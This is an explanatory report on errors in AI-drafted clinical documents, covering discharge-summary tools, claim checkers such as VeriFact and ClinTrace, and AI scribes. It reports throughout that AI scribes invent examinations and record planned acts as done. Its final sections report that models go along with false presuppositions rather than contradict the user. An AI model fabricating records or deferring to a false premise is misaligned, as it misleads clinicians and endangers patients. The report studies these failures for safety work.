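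The researchers then removed or replaced the marked passages in the 100 summaries by doctors. Llama 2 produced 2.60 unsupported passages per summary after training on the originals and 1.55 after training on the cleaned versions. The number of missing key facts hardly changed, so the model did not improve by writing less about the patient.

GPT-4 was given five example summaries in its prompt, without further training. Its average was 0.70 with the original examples, 0.40 with cleaned ones and 0.45 with none. Each average comes from only 20 summaries, so these differences could be due to chance. But they are consistent with the idea that a few doctors' summaries can lead a model to add details missing from the record.

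### Comparisons from 2025

Later studies compared models' drafts with doctors' work. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*, reviewers rated both kinds of narrative similarly for overall quality and preferred neither. The models' narratives were more concise and coherent but also more likely to contain errors, although the potential for harm was low.

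Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, asked physicians to revise hospital courses from 100 admissions until they met a quality standard. The physicians changed 31.5% of the text in the model's drafts and 44.8% of the text in those written by other physicians. But senior doctors who reviewed the revised notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust polished output and overlook its mistakes. If it affected these physicians, they changed less of the AI drafts partly because they missed errors.

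Newer models can still report a comparison that nobody made. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care* describes an AI summary of a simulated patient record that gave "worsening control" of diabetes as the reason for a higher dose. A clinician who checked the record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test, so there was no second result to compare with the first. The AI's explanation was plausible because diabetes often gets worse before a doctor raises the dose.

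### The MedAgentBrief pilot

Few studies have followed model-drafted discharge summaries into daily hospital work. Researchers at Stanford did so with MedAgentBrief, a tool that writes hospital courses in several steps. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes its development on 30 patients who had spent two to 14 days in hospital. The model first writes a draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, it then revises the draft using the other notes in chronological order. Finally, it looks for unsupported claims and adds citations.

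This procedure scored higher than a single prompt with every model the developers tried, though it cost more to run. The score in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* measures whether the summary includes the facts it should, so it doesn't show how many unsupported statements the last step removes.

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the pilot ran for ten weeks, from August to October 2025, on a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians. The tool used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and sent the physicians a new draft for each patient every morning. Each statement linked to its source note, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). The physicians could edit or ignore the drafts, and they used text from them in 57% of 384 discharges.

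They also gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88 and rated one as likely to cause moderate harm.

The 2% is the share of drafts, not statements, in which a physician reported something invented, so it isn't comparable with the rates for older models. With only two cases in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The sample also favored drafts that physicians used. They rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't, and they may have rejected some of the unused drafts because of errors.

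Physicians are also unlikely to report an unsupported statement that happens to be true, such as "tolerated the procedure well" after a procedure that did go well. Stanford's Dr. April Liang, one of the researchers, found the drafts especially helpful for patients with long, complex stays whom she met shortly before discharge. For those patients, a physician is also least able to check the draft from memory.

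The draft rated as moderate harm misled by omission. It correctly reported that the patient had changed from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader would naturally assume that the oral drug continued the treatment. A check of each sentence against the notes would have found nothing wrong. Two independent reviewers later concluded that the draft posed no risk.

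Physicians' burnout scores fell during the pilot, but there was no control group. Physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, while the record software's logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. The researchers' explanation is that checking a draft feels like less effort than writing one. Stanford kept using the tool for another six months and turned it off in April 2026, before introducing a similar one from its record software supplier.

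### Drafts that end the night before

The software wrote its drafts overnight, but patients go home during the day. According to epocrates, many of the missing items were events that happened after the software wrote the draft. Others were laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes, or details the model had not treated as important.

In an invented example, a woman enters hospital at 2 p.m. on Monday and leaves at 2 p.m. on Thursday. The software writes the last draft at midnight on Wednesday, using progress notes only up to 10 a.m. that day. The draft therefore includes nothing from the last 28 hours of her stay, which is 39% of the total. If she falls on Wednesday evening or develops a fever on Thursday morning, the draft will not mention it.

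A gap at the end of the draft can do harm because the draft looks finished. A hospital course is written in the past tense and from the end of the stay, and models learn that form from doctors who wrote after the last events. The sentence "her hospital course was uncomplicated" therefore reads as a claim about all three days, even though it may have been faithful to the notes at midnight and become false by morning. The links do not help, because they lead to real notes that support the sentence for the period they cover. Physicians in the pilot never reported a citation error.

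A reviewer will record an omission if the draft doesn't mention the fall, but could just as well record an inaccuracy if the draft also contains "uncomplicated". The 25% and the 20% in the pilot therefore probably share some causes, and the low figure for hallucinations is weak evidence about claims that had gone out of date.

Old text can mislead even when the model copies it exactly. In the study of patients with HIV, Adams and colleagues describe a summary that included the phrase "Rest - as per assessment", copied word for word from an earlier note. By discharge the patient was gravely ill, and the clinicians marked the phrase as incorrect.

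A physician who has been on the ward all day can add a fall or fever missing from the draft, but one who takes over on the day of discharge may not know about it. A draft that looks complete gives her no reason to ask. A hospital could reduce this risk by running the software again when the physician opens the discharge summary, and by printing the time of the latest note above the text. From a line such as "Based on notes up to Wednesday, 10 a.m.", she would know which hours to check.

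### Checking a summary claim by claim

Linking statements to notes while drafting is one way to make a summary checkable. Another is to give the finished text to separate software. Chung and colleagues built VeriFact for this purpose, and its procedure has three steps:

1. **Split.** A language model breaks the summary into short claims with one subject and one statement each. The same model does this with the patient's notes and stores the results as facts in a searchable database.
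2. **Retrieve.** For each claim, the software searches the database for similar facts, using both meaning and shared words. It ranks the results and keeps up to 50, together with the type of note, the type of author and the time.
3. **Label.** An *LLM judge*, a language model with instructions to assess text, reads the claim and the retrieved facts. It labels the claim Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and gives a reason.

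"Not Supported" covers claims that the notes contradict or only partly support. "Not Addressed" covers claims about matters the notes do not mention, and most unsupported observations belong in this category.

In one example, a model summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. VeriFact found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. One unsupported claim was that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse, but according to the notes, he needed the tube for a procedure. VeriFact also found no mention of the vomiting that the summary listed among his first symptoms.

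Errors can arise at every step. A sentence in one summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had not found. When the software split this sentence into claims, one claim was that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot check for. In the second step, the judge can use only the facts that the search returns. Results improved as the number of facts rose from five to 50, and Chung and colleagues think that more would help further.

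To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from the summaries of 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement. The majority label was used, and other physicians settled the remaining disagreements.

| Text by a model, split into | Agreement between clinicians | Agreement of VeriFact with the clinicians' final label |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
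| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but their comparison favours the software. They measured VeriFact's agreement with a majority decision, but measured the clinicians' agreement with one another. A majority vote removes many of the stray errors that individual clinicians make, so almost any competent judge will agree with the majority more often than with a single colleague.

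Agreement is also high because the notes support most claims in these summaries, which makes those claims easy to judge. Where at least one clinician had labelled a short claim Not Supported, the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time, and for Not Addressed, 31%. Agreement would be about this low if usually only one of the three clinicians objected. Some of those lone objections may have been right, in which case the vote labelled a real problem "Supported" and VeriFact was scored as correct for missing it.

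VeriFact was particularly weak at detecting statements that the notes do not mention. The version that Chung and colleagues analysed in detail labelled no sentence in the models' summaries Not Addressed. Merging the two negative labels improves its results, but then a doctor can't tell whether a statement contradicts the record or is missing from it.

*AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system that goes further and rewrites weakly supported passages before a clinician sees the draft. The paper presents this as help for the clinician's review, not a replacement for it. Automatic rewriting can remove an invented drug or date, but the BiPAP sentence shows that it can also introduce a new error using only words from the notes.

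### Attention as a sign of support

*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinTrace, a system that estimates where a sentence came from without using a second model. It uses *attention weights*, which a language model calculates whenever it produces a token. These numbers determine how strongly each earlier token influences the computation.

For each new token t, the software averages the weights over all parts of the model. It then adds up the weights within each sentence of the source and takes the highest total:

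cₜ = maxₛ Σᵢ aₜ(i),

where aₜ(i) is the average weight on source token i, and the sum covers the tokens in source sentence s. If 60% of the weight falls on one source sentence, the token scores 0.6. If the weight is spread evenly over 20 sentences, it scores 0.05. ClinTrace combines the token scores into one score for each sentence in the summary and flags the sentences with the lowest scores. In one example, the lowest score went to a sentence about a doctor emphasising the need for further investigation, which the doctor had never done.

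Yan and colleagues tested the method on online consultations and radiology reports, not on discharge summaries. It identified the right source sentences with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong links, of over 92% for radiology and 88% for consultations. Detecting unsupported sentences was harder. With a model that had extra medical training, a supported sentence scored higher than an unsupported one in 77% of random pairs, compared with 59% for a general-purpose model and 50% for guessing.

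When the researchers used the medical model and withheld the lowest-scoring fifth of the output, the share of faithful sentences in the rest rose from 61.7% to 72.6%. Out of 100 sentences, this would withhold about 16 unfaithful and four faithful ones, leaving about 22 unfaithful sentences among the 80 that the doctor sees without a warning. The method takes little compute, so it can be added to other checks, but it can't replace them.

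### Copied phrases and "no events"

All these methods compare a summary with the notes. Suppose a doctor inserts "lungs clear" from a template without listening to the patient's chest, and colleagues copy the phrase into the next four daily notes. A model then writes "lungs remained clear throughout" and links the statement to all five notes. VeriFact would find five matching facts and label the statement Supported. ClinTrace would probably give it a high score too, since the model would have a suitable sentence to attend to. A reader who follows the links could easily think that doctors had listened to the patient's chest five times.

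Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats the record as the truth, including outdated text that doctors have copied and errors they have corrected in newer notes. A note's time and type of author do not show whether a phrase was typed, copied or inserted from a template. Record software can supply this information, as it did for Rule and colleagues, and a checker could use it to count five copies of a phrase as one source.

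Checking a summary against the notes can also flag a real observation. If the physician sees the patient walk to the bathroom and adds "walked to the bathroom unaided this morning" to the draft, the correct label is Not Addressed, because no earlier note mentions it. In the test, VeriFact agreed with clinicians less often on summaries written by doctors, who knew things not in the notes. Chung and colleagues expect its accuracy to fall when doctors edit a model's draft. A physician in a hurry could clear the warning by deleting her own observation and still leave in the copied lung examination.

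Claims that nothing happened are even harder to check. One entry is enough to support "The patient had a fever on Tuesday", but no single entry could support "No acute events during the stay", because it covers the whole stay. One record of a fall would refute it, but the checker has to find that record. A search for text similar to "no acute events" will tend to return other notes with the same stock phrase, while "found on floor beside bed, 3 a.m." shares hardly any words with it. Stays in Adams's data average 703 sentences, so retrieving 50 would cover about 7% of the notes.

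A model that accepts long inputs can read all 703 sentences, which would solve the search problem but would only show that nobody had recorded an event. To support the claim, a checker would also have to establish who or what was observing the patient, and when. For the woman who stayed from Monday to Thursday, the checker could list the times of the nursing entries and monitor readings, search them for falls, fevers and transfers, and report the gaps. The summary could then read "no falls or fever recorded; no entries after 10 a.m. on Wednesday", and the physician would know what to ask the nurse before the patient goes home.

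## AI scribes that record examinations nobody performed

A doctor who used an AI scribe found that it had "made up a whole neurological exam". The doctor had not performed one, but had mentioned one or two neurological findings aloud, and suspected that the software had predicted the rest from those. *AI scribes in practice* (2025), an article by Avant, an Australian insurer of doctors, describes this case and other mistakes that doctors noticed, such as a breast cancer recorded on the wrong side and a contraceptive pill recorded for a man.

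An invented normal neurological examination is harder to notice than a contraceptive pill in a man's record. The full examination covers eye movements, strength, reflexes, sensation and coordination, and a colleague who reads that all of these were normal has less reason to worry about a stroke. The report is one unnamed doctor's recollection, and neither the recording nor the note is public, but it is plausible given what these products receive and have to produce.

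### What a recording of an examination contains

Suppose a doctor tests the strength of a patient's arms. The phone on her desk may record "push against my hand" and "now the other side", but she has no reason to announce that both arms are normal. The recording then contains evidence of the test but not of its result. If she listens to the patient's heart in silence, the recording contains no evidence of the examination or what she found. The note still has a heading for examination findings, and the doctors' notes that models learn from usually have something under that heading.

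Maxim Topaz, who studies nursing and data science at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner, a medical news outlet, that scribes tend to fill such gaps with plausible wording.

Invented examinations are also hard to count because doctors can examine a patient without speaking. If a note contains "lungs clear" and the transcript has no mention of the lungs, the doctor may have listened to them silently or not at all. A researcher who has only the transcript can't tell which.

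Telephone consultations avoid this difficulty because the doctor cannot have examined the patient. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. One scribe's note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

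### Four kinds of error

The description of the rash probably came from the patient, so the note was wrong about who had seen it. Moving such a description from Subjective to Objective presents a patient's report as a clinician's observation. A doctor who sees the patient a week later may then compare the rash with an examination that nobody performed. Fox and colleagues found 42 such entries in ten consultations, from two of the three products. After they merged repeated reports of the same mistake, about 13 errors remained. They could not calculate a rate because their data did not reliably show which of the other consultations had also been remote.

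A scribe can also record a planned act as done. Tierney, Gayre and colleagues (2024) described early experience with scribes at the Permanente Medical Group in California, and AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* gives an example from the same group. A physician mentioned scheduling a patient's prostate examination, and the note recorded that the examination had taken place. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) with reception, but the note recorded that the clinic had done it that day.

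Recording an examination that nobody performed can stop the real one from happening. A colleague who reads that a patient needs a prostate examination may check whether he has had it, but one who reads that he has had it will probably not check. Errors can also occur when doctors change their minds aloud. In another consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and two products recorded the thumb splint as applied.

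Models sometimes write a negative statement about something nobody mentioned. Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, had models write notes from transcripts of simulated ward rounds. One note said, "No transfusion indicated at present, given stability," though nobody on the round had mentioned a transfusion. A reader will assume that the team considered one and decided against it because the patient was stable.

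Finally, a model can make a finding broader than what was said. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked notes against transcripts. One note reported "No stiffness or loss of motion in joints", although the consultation had covered only the neck. Avant's neurological examination may be the same error on a larger scale, if the one or two spoken findings were real. A broadened finding is harder to reject than an entirely invented one because part of it is true, so a doctor who remembers checking the neck may accept the whole line.

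### 12,999 sentences checked against transcripts

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each with 25 notes and a different prompt or procedure. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and mostly recorded British primary care consultations in which actors played the patients. The 450 notes apparently include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison.

Fifty doctors were paid £5 a note to check the notes. Two of them checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and labelled a sentence a hallucination if they found no evidence for it. They also labelled as omissions any relevant statements in the transcript that were missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

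| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

The notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions each, or about nine omissions for every hallucination. The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly makes omissions look only a little over twice as common.

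Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were *fabrications*, which had no basis in the transcript, and 56 were *negations*, which denied a relevant fact. In 33, the model mixed up separate topics. In the other 20, it added a cause that the doctor had not stated, as when one note called a patient's chest pain "possibly stress related".

An error was *major* if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two authors then estimated the risk of the major errors with a method adapted from medical device certification, which combines an error's frequency with the harm it could do. They based frequency on the number of errors per 25 notes. The harm scale ran from a minor, short-lived injury to one patient up to the deaths of several. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which may contain instructions for a colleague to follow.

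This grading works better for wrong instructions than for invented normal findings. If a note includes "lungs clear" without evidence, the phrase is a hallucination under the study's rules, but whether it could change the treatment depends on the state of the patient's lungs, and the doctors grading it had only a transcript. Counting by sentence also understates invented examinations, because a sentence that lists normal reflexes, strength, sensation and balance counts once, the same as a sentence with one wrong word.

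In one of the major errors, a stock phrase made an omission worse. A patient reported tiredness and feeling hot, but the note left out both symptoms and included the phrase "No other significant symptoms." If the note had only left them out, the next doctor would have had no information about fever and might have asked. The phrase instead implied that the patient had neither symptom. It is useful when a doctor has asked about other symptoms and remembers the answers, but a model can write it after any list of symptoms, even an incomplete one.

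### Which prompts changed the rates

The number of errors depended heavily on the instructions. Asgari and colleagues published these counts, each for 25 notes:

| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: revised structure and style | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: extract a list of facts first | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 6: output in fixed data fields | at most 4 | 61 | 130 |
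| 11: fixed fields, revised instructions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The prompt in Experiment 3 already forbade the model to add anything the transcript did not mention, and described every decision as a matter of life or death. The prompt in Experiment 8 dropped the dramatic wording and gave more specific rules. The model had to leave out any section the transcript had no information about, put only signs from a physical examination under examination findings, and record the important negatives the clinician had elicited. It could also mark a problem's status as unknown.

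These rules address the errors described above quite directly, but the evidence that they reduced hallucinations is weak. Even if the two prompts were equally good, five major hallucinations would split four to one or more unevenly in about three in eight such comparisons. Several rules also changed together, so the result doesn't show which ones helped. The fall in omissions is much larger and therefore more convincing.

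Experiment 5 gave the clearest result about hallucinations. The model broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from that list. This method produced 54 hallucinations, compared with nine in Experiment 3, even though it sounds like a safeguard. Perhaps the short facts lost the context showing who had said something or whether it had already happened.

The later prompts may also do worse on new patients, because the team refined them on the same kind of mock consultations that it used for testing. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from its product.

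### From a sentence rate to a note rate

A doctor signs whole notes, so she needs to know how many notes contain an error. If each sentence is a hallucination with probability r, independently of the others, a note of n sentences contains at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences. With r = 0.0147, the formula gives a 35% chance that a note of that length contains at least one hallucination. For major hallucinations alone, it gives 17%. The chance of at least one hallucination of any kind would be 14% for a ten-sentence note and 52% for a 50-sentence note.

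The independence assumption is wrong, because one experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. Errors may also cluster within a note, since a model that invents an examination may write three or four unsupported sentences in a row. If hallucinations always came in threes, the same 191 sentences would affect only about 14% of the notes. The 35% is therefore a rough estimate and probably too high, but the per-sentence rate of 1.47% on its own makes a 29-sentence note seem much safer than it is.

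### An audit of three commercial products

Fox and colleagues counted by note from the start. They tested three products on the market in the summer of 2026, using 142 consultations: recorded British mock visits from the same collection, American outpatient visits, and scenarios they wrote themselves. The products generated 565 notes.

AI models did most of the counting. One model searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then read the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject each proposed error if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled any disagreements. This left 618 reports of errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

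A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 of these reports, and an outside clinician with 12 of 12. However, both also agreed with every report they saw that the panel had rejected, 13 in total. Either the panel rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when somebody shows them a possible mistake, and the audit can't establish which. When the researchers told one of the models to review a sample of the notes more leniently, keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share of those notes counted as affected rose from 28% to 97%.

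The figure of one note in three therefore comes from a strict test, and it covers far more than invented observations. The largest group of errors involved allergies and medicines. The next largest was names and sexes that the products had made up. In one case, the recording didn't capture the patient's name, and the note called the patient Gemzar, the name of a chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to a patient's record would not need to guess a name. Without the invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%.

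The audit's 31.3% is close to the formula's 35% largely by accident, so it does little to confirm it. The audit counts omissions and wrong doses as well as additions, while the formula covers only hallucinations by an older model. On the British mock consultations alone, the audit's rate was 43.4%.

### Physicians who rated their own drafts

Consultations with actors can't show what happens with real patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 physicians who volunteered produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and rated 356 of the drafts.

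They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe got something from the real conversation wrong, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they gave at least one error a 4 or 5. One of these drafts wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

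The survey defined a hallucination as made-up information that was inaccurate and that nobody had discussed. A physician following this definition would not report "lungs clear" if she had listened to the lungs and found them clear without saying so. She might not report it even if she hadn't listened, as long as she had no reason to doubt it. So the 11.5% probably leaves out most unsupported observations that were true or seemed likely to be. Physicians also gave low severity ratings to invented events with no obvious medical consequence. One draft recorded advice on substance abuse that the clinician had never given, and this error is among the examples with a severity of 0.

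### Notes from simulated intensive care rounds

On ward rounds, unlike in clinic visits, the team presents its findings aloud. Verma and colleagues used transcripts of five rounds that clinicians acted out in a real intensive care unit. Two physicians broke each case into separate pieces of information, then a third joined them to check whether the models' notes contained each piece.

| Model | Correct | Omitted | Partly wrong or incomplete | Added | Length of note |
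|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 21.6% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 535 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 1,094 words |

The newer model wrote twice as much and left out less than half as much, but it also added more. With ten notes, the increase in additions could be due to chance. The physicians did not agree especially well before discussing their ratings, and they knew which model had written each note.

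Some of the additions in the study may have come from the plan's headings. To reduce omissions, the researchers had divided the plan by organ system, and the models sometimes wrote plans for hormones or blood although the team had not discussed them. The line about the transfusion was one of these additions. Another note included "will clarify with the patient" about *code status* (whether to attempt resuscitation), but nobody had agreed to do that. Like "will continue to monitor", the phrase can make a colleague think somebody has taken on the task.

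The raters judged most errors to have little or no potential for harm. That seems fair for an unnecessary line about hormones, but a promise to ask about resuscitation is more harmful if it leads everyone else to assume somebody has asked.

### How well can the signing doctor catch these errors?

The usual safeguard is that a clinician reads and signs every note. Regulators also depend on this review. In Great Britain, according to Fox and colleagues, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device because the summary is for a clinician to review.

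The doctor is well qualified to check the note because she knows what she did. She should have little trouble rejecting a physical examination in the note of a telephone call, but the note of an ordinary visit is harder to check. To verify "reflexes normal, sensation intact", she has to remember whether she tested both, perhaps after seeing ten more patients. Normal findings also fit her general impression that the patient was well, so nothing prompts her to question them.

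The figures from Davis measure how much physicians edit, but not how many errors they catch. In the 960 notes with data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. If hallucinations were as common in those 143 notes as in the rated drafts, about 16 unchanged notes would have entered the record with a hallucination. The real number may well be lower, because physicians have more reason to leave a good note alone. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

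A direct test of whether doctors catch invented findings before signing would add plausible normal findings to draft notes and count how many the doctors removed. Fox and colleagues did not measure what doctors catch, and they call such a study the obvious next step. Taylor Anderson, who led a 2025 comparison of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examined the note after the clinician had edited it.

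Related evidence suggests that clinicians miss many errors. Verma and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary intensive care rounds, in which presenters communicated 38.9% of the laboratory data inaccurately and their teams noticed only 7.8% of the errors. Most of those errors were omissions in spoken presentations, which are harder to notice than a false statement on a screen, so the detection rate can't be applied directly to AI notes. In the New York study of hospital courses, senior doctors also found more inaccuracies in AI drafts than in physicians' drafts, even after revision.

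Even good reviewers would miss some errors. At the rate reported in Davis, a doctor with 20 visits a day would receive two or three drafts containing a hallucination. If she corrected 80% of them, a figure assumed for illustration, she would still sign a note containing a hallucination about every other day.

Reviewers would do better if they could check something other than their memory:

| Error | Example | What a reviewer could check |
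|---|---|---|
| Invented examination | A rash "examined" by telephone | The type of appointment |
| Planned act recorded as done | An ECG that reception still had to book | The list of orders, or the tracing itself |
| Silence turned into a negative | "No transfusion indicated" | Whether anyone raised the subject in the transcript |
| Finding widened | The neck becomes all joints | Which part of the body the transcript mentions |

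Software could do some of this automatically. For telephone appointments, a scribe could leave out the examination section or require the doctor to fill it in. An LLM judge could mark every finding that has no match in the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the audit, concludes that such judges are much better at checking what a note contains than at noticing what is missing. That suits this task, because invented findings are in the note. But the judge would also mark every real finding that the doctor didn't mention aloud. A doctor who sees 15 warnings on each note, most of them about things she did, will soon stop reading them.

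### Saying the findings aloud

Avant advises doctors to speak their findings aloud during the examination, after warning the patient that they will use medical jargon and explain it afterwards. If the doctor says "reflexes normal on both sides", the scribe has a source for the phrase, and a reviewer can find it in the transcript. The 15 warnings might then fall to two or three, which is few enough to read.

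The simulated rounds provide some support for the idea that speaking findings aloud prevents invented ones. Verma and colleagues give examples of additions to the problem lists, possible diagnoses and plans, but none to the examination findings, laboratory values or images, which the team had presented aloud. Ten notes from acted cases can't establish the idea, but the pattern is what one would expect if it were true.

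Saying findings aloud takes time, and a doctor may not want to describe a suspicious lump before she has thought about how to tell the patient. She also has to mention things she notices without testing for them, such as a limp or a pale face, because the recording doesn't capture them. Nor does saying a finding aloud prove that she checked for it, since a doctor who used to insert "lungs clear" from a template can just as easily say it without using a stethoscope.

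Partial dictation may even lead to errors. In Avant's example, the doctor had spoken one or two findings, and the scribe supplied the rest of the examination. Doctors can also say what they did not examine, for instance "I have not tested sensation today", but a scribe can ignore or omit such statements. The doctor on the telephone said that an examination was impossible, and one product recorded an examination anyway. On one of the simulated rounds, the team stated that there was no report on the patient's surgical wound, and the older model left that out of the note. The doctor therefore still has to check that the note says what she did not examine and does not list a normal finding instead.

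## Why models fill a heading instead of leaving it blank

Suppose a doctor types "write the overnight progress note" into the hospital's software, which passes the request to a language model without any nursing entries or monitor readings. The model has nothing to base a note on, but it may still write "No acute events overnight, vital signs stable." It may also make up exam findings when a template has the heading "Physical examination" with nothing under it.

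People rarely ask for an overnight note unless someone knows what happened during the night, so the request presupposes an observer. Linguists call it *accommodation* when a hearer accepts what a speaker presupposes and carries on. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example "I have to take my dog to the vet". Most hearers accept that the speaker has a dog, though they are less likely to accept the same sentence about a penguin.

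Accommodation is usually harmless between colleagues. A junior doctor who gets the request can assume that somebody was watching the patient, then find the night nurse and ask. A model without access to the ward can't ask anyone, so it can only continue the text.

Accommodation also explains only part of the invented sentence. The heading "Physical examination" suggests that somebody examined the patient, but not that the lungs were clear. The model takes that finding from the wording that usually follows such headings. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) lists passages that a model memorised from clinical notes and the section each came from. One passage, from the psychiatric part of a review of systems, rules out 13 problems in a row, including suicidal thoughts. In one of the paper's tests, ten standard sections accounted for 80.1% of the memorised tokens.

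### Questions about speeches that never took place

Sieker and colleagues tested whether models accept plainly false presuppositions. They wrote yes-or-no questions in German about politicians who were supposedly active at another party's conference. One question was whether the audience had applauded after a leading Social Democrat gave a speech to the Christian Democrats. The speech never happened, so a good answer has to correct the question.

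The researchers used seven types of words and constructions that trigger presuppositions, 23 in all, including verbs such as "regret" and "stop", possessives and time clauses. They combined each trigger with three sentence forms, a likely or unlikely activity and eight pairings of parties to make 1,104 prompts. Each model answered every prompt three times, and seven annotators classified the answers.

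| Model | Accepted the false presupposition | Unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 6.0% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.0% | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.5% | 6.1% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o accepted false presuppositions more often when they were plausible, which is the most relevant result for clinical notes. It accepted 18.1% of those about ordinary conference activities, such as speeches, and 1.9% of those about odd ones, such as karaoke. The type of trigger mattered less, with acceptance rates from 4.2% to 13.8%. A quiet night or a normal examination is much more plausible than a politician's speech to a rival party, so a model is probably even less likely to question it.

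Ignorance explains only some of these errors. In a companion study, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked the same models about German parties' positions, both directly and in questions that presupposed the wrong position. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected only 38.1% of the false presuppositions. Even when all six of its direct answers about a position were correct, it rejected the false version in all three attempts only 53% of the time.

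Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. GPT-4o answered direct questions correctly 89.5% of the time when the answer was yes, and 63.6% when it was no. A preference for "yes" would produce the same pattern. Either tendency would be a problem when the correct response to a doctor's request is that there is nothing to report.

### Reasoning models and requests for a report

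These models date from 2024 or earlier, and many newer ones write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether this helps. They gave the models about 13,000 claims, 1,945 of them about health, each worded in five ways. The mildest wording was a neutral question, such as whether the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile. The two strongest were a request for help with an article confirming the claim and a demand for a report on it.

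Those last two forms are closest to note writing because the user wants a finished document. The table shows the share of false claims that each model contradicted with reasoning on.

| Model | Neutral question | Request for an article | Demand for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8% | 50.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0% | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9% | 61.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
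| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 68.1% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 70.3% | 58.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted 84.0% of the false claims when the user asked about them neutrally, but only 58.8% of the same claims when the user demanded a report. The model evidently had the knowledge to reject many of the claims that it did not contradict in the reports.

Reasoning improved overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still left 26–42% of false claims unchallenged. They did about as badly on health, where they contradicted 61–74% of false claims with reasoning, and reasoning improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's result by less than two points.

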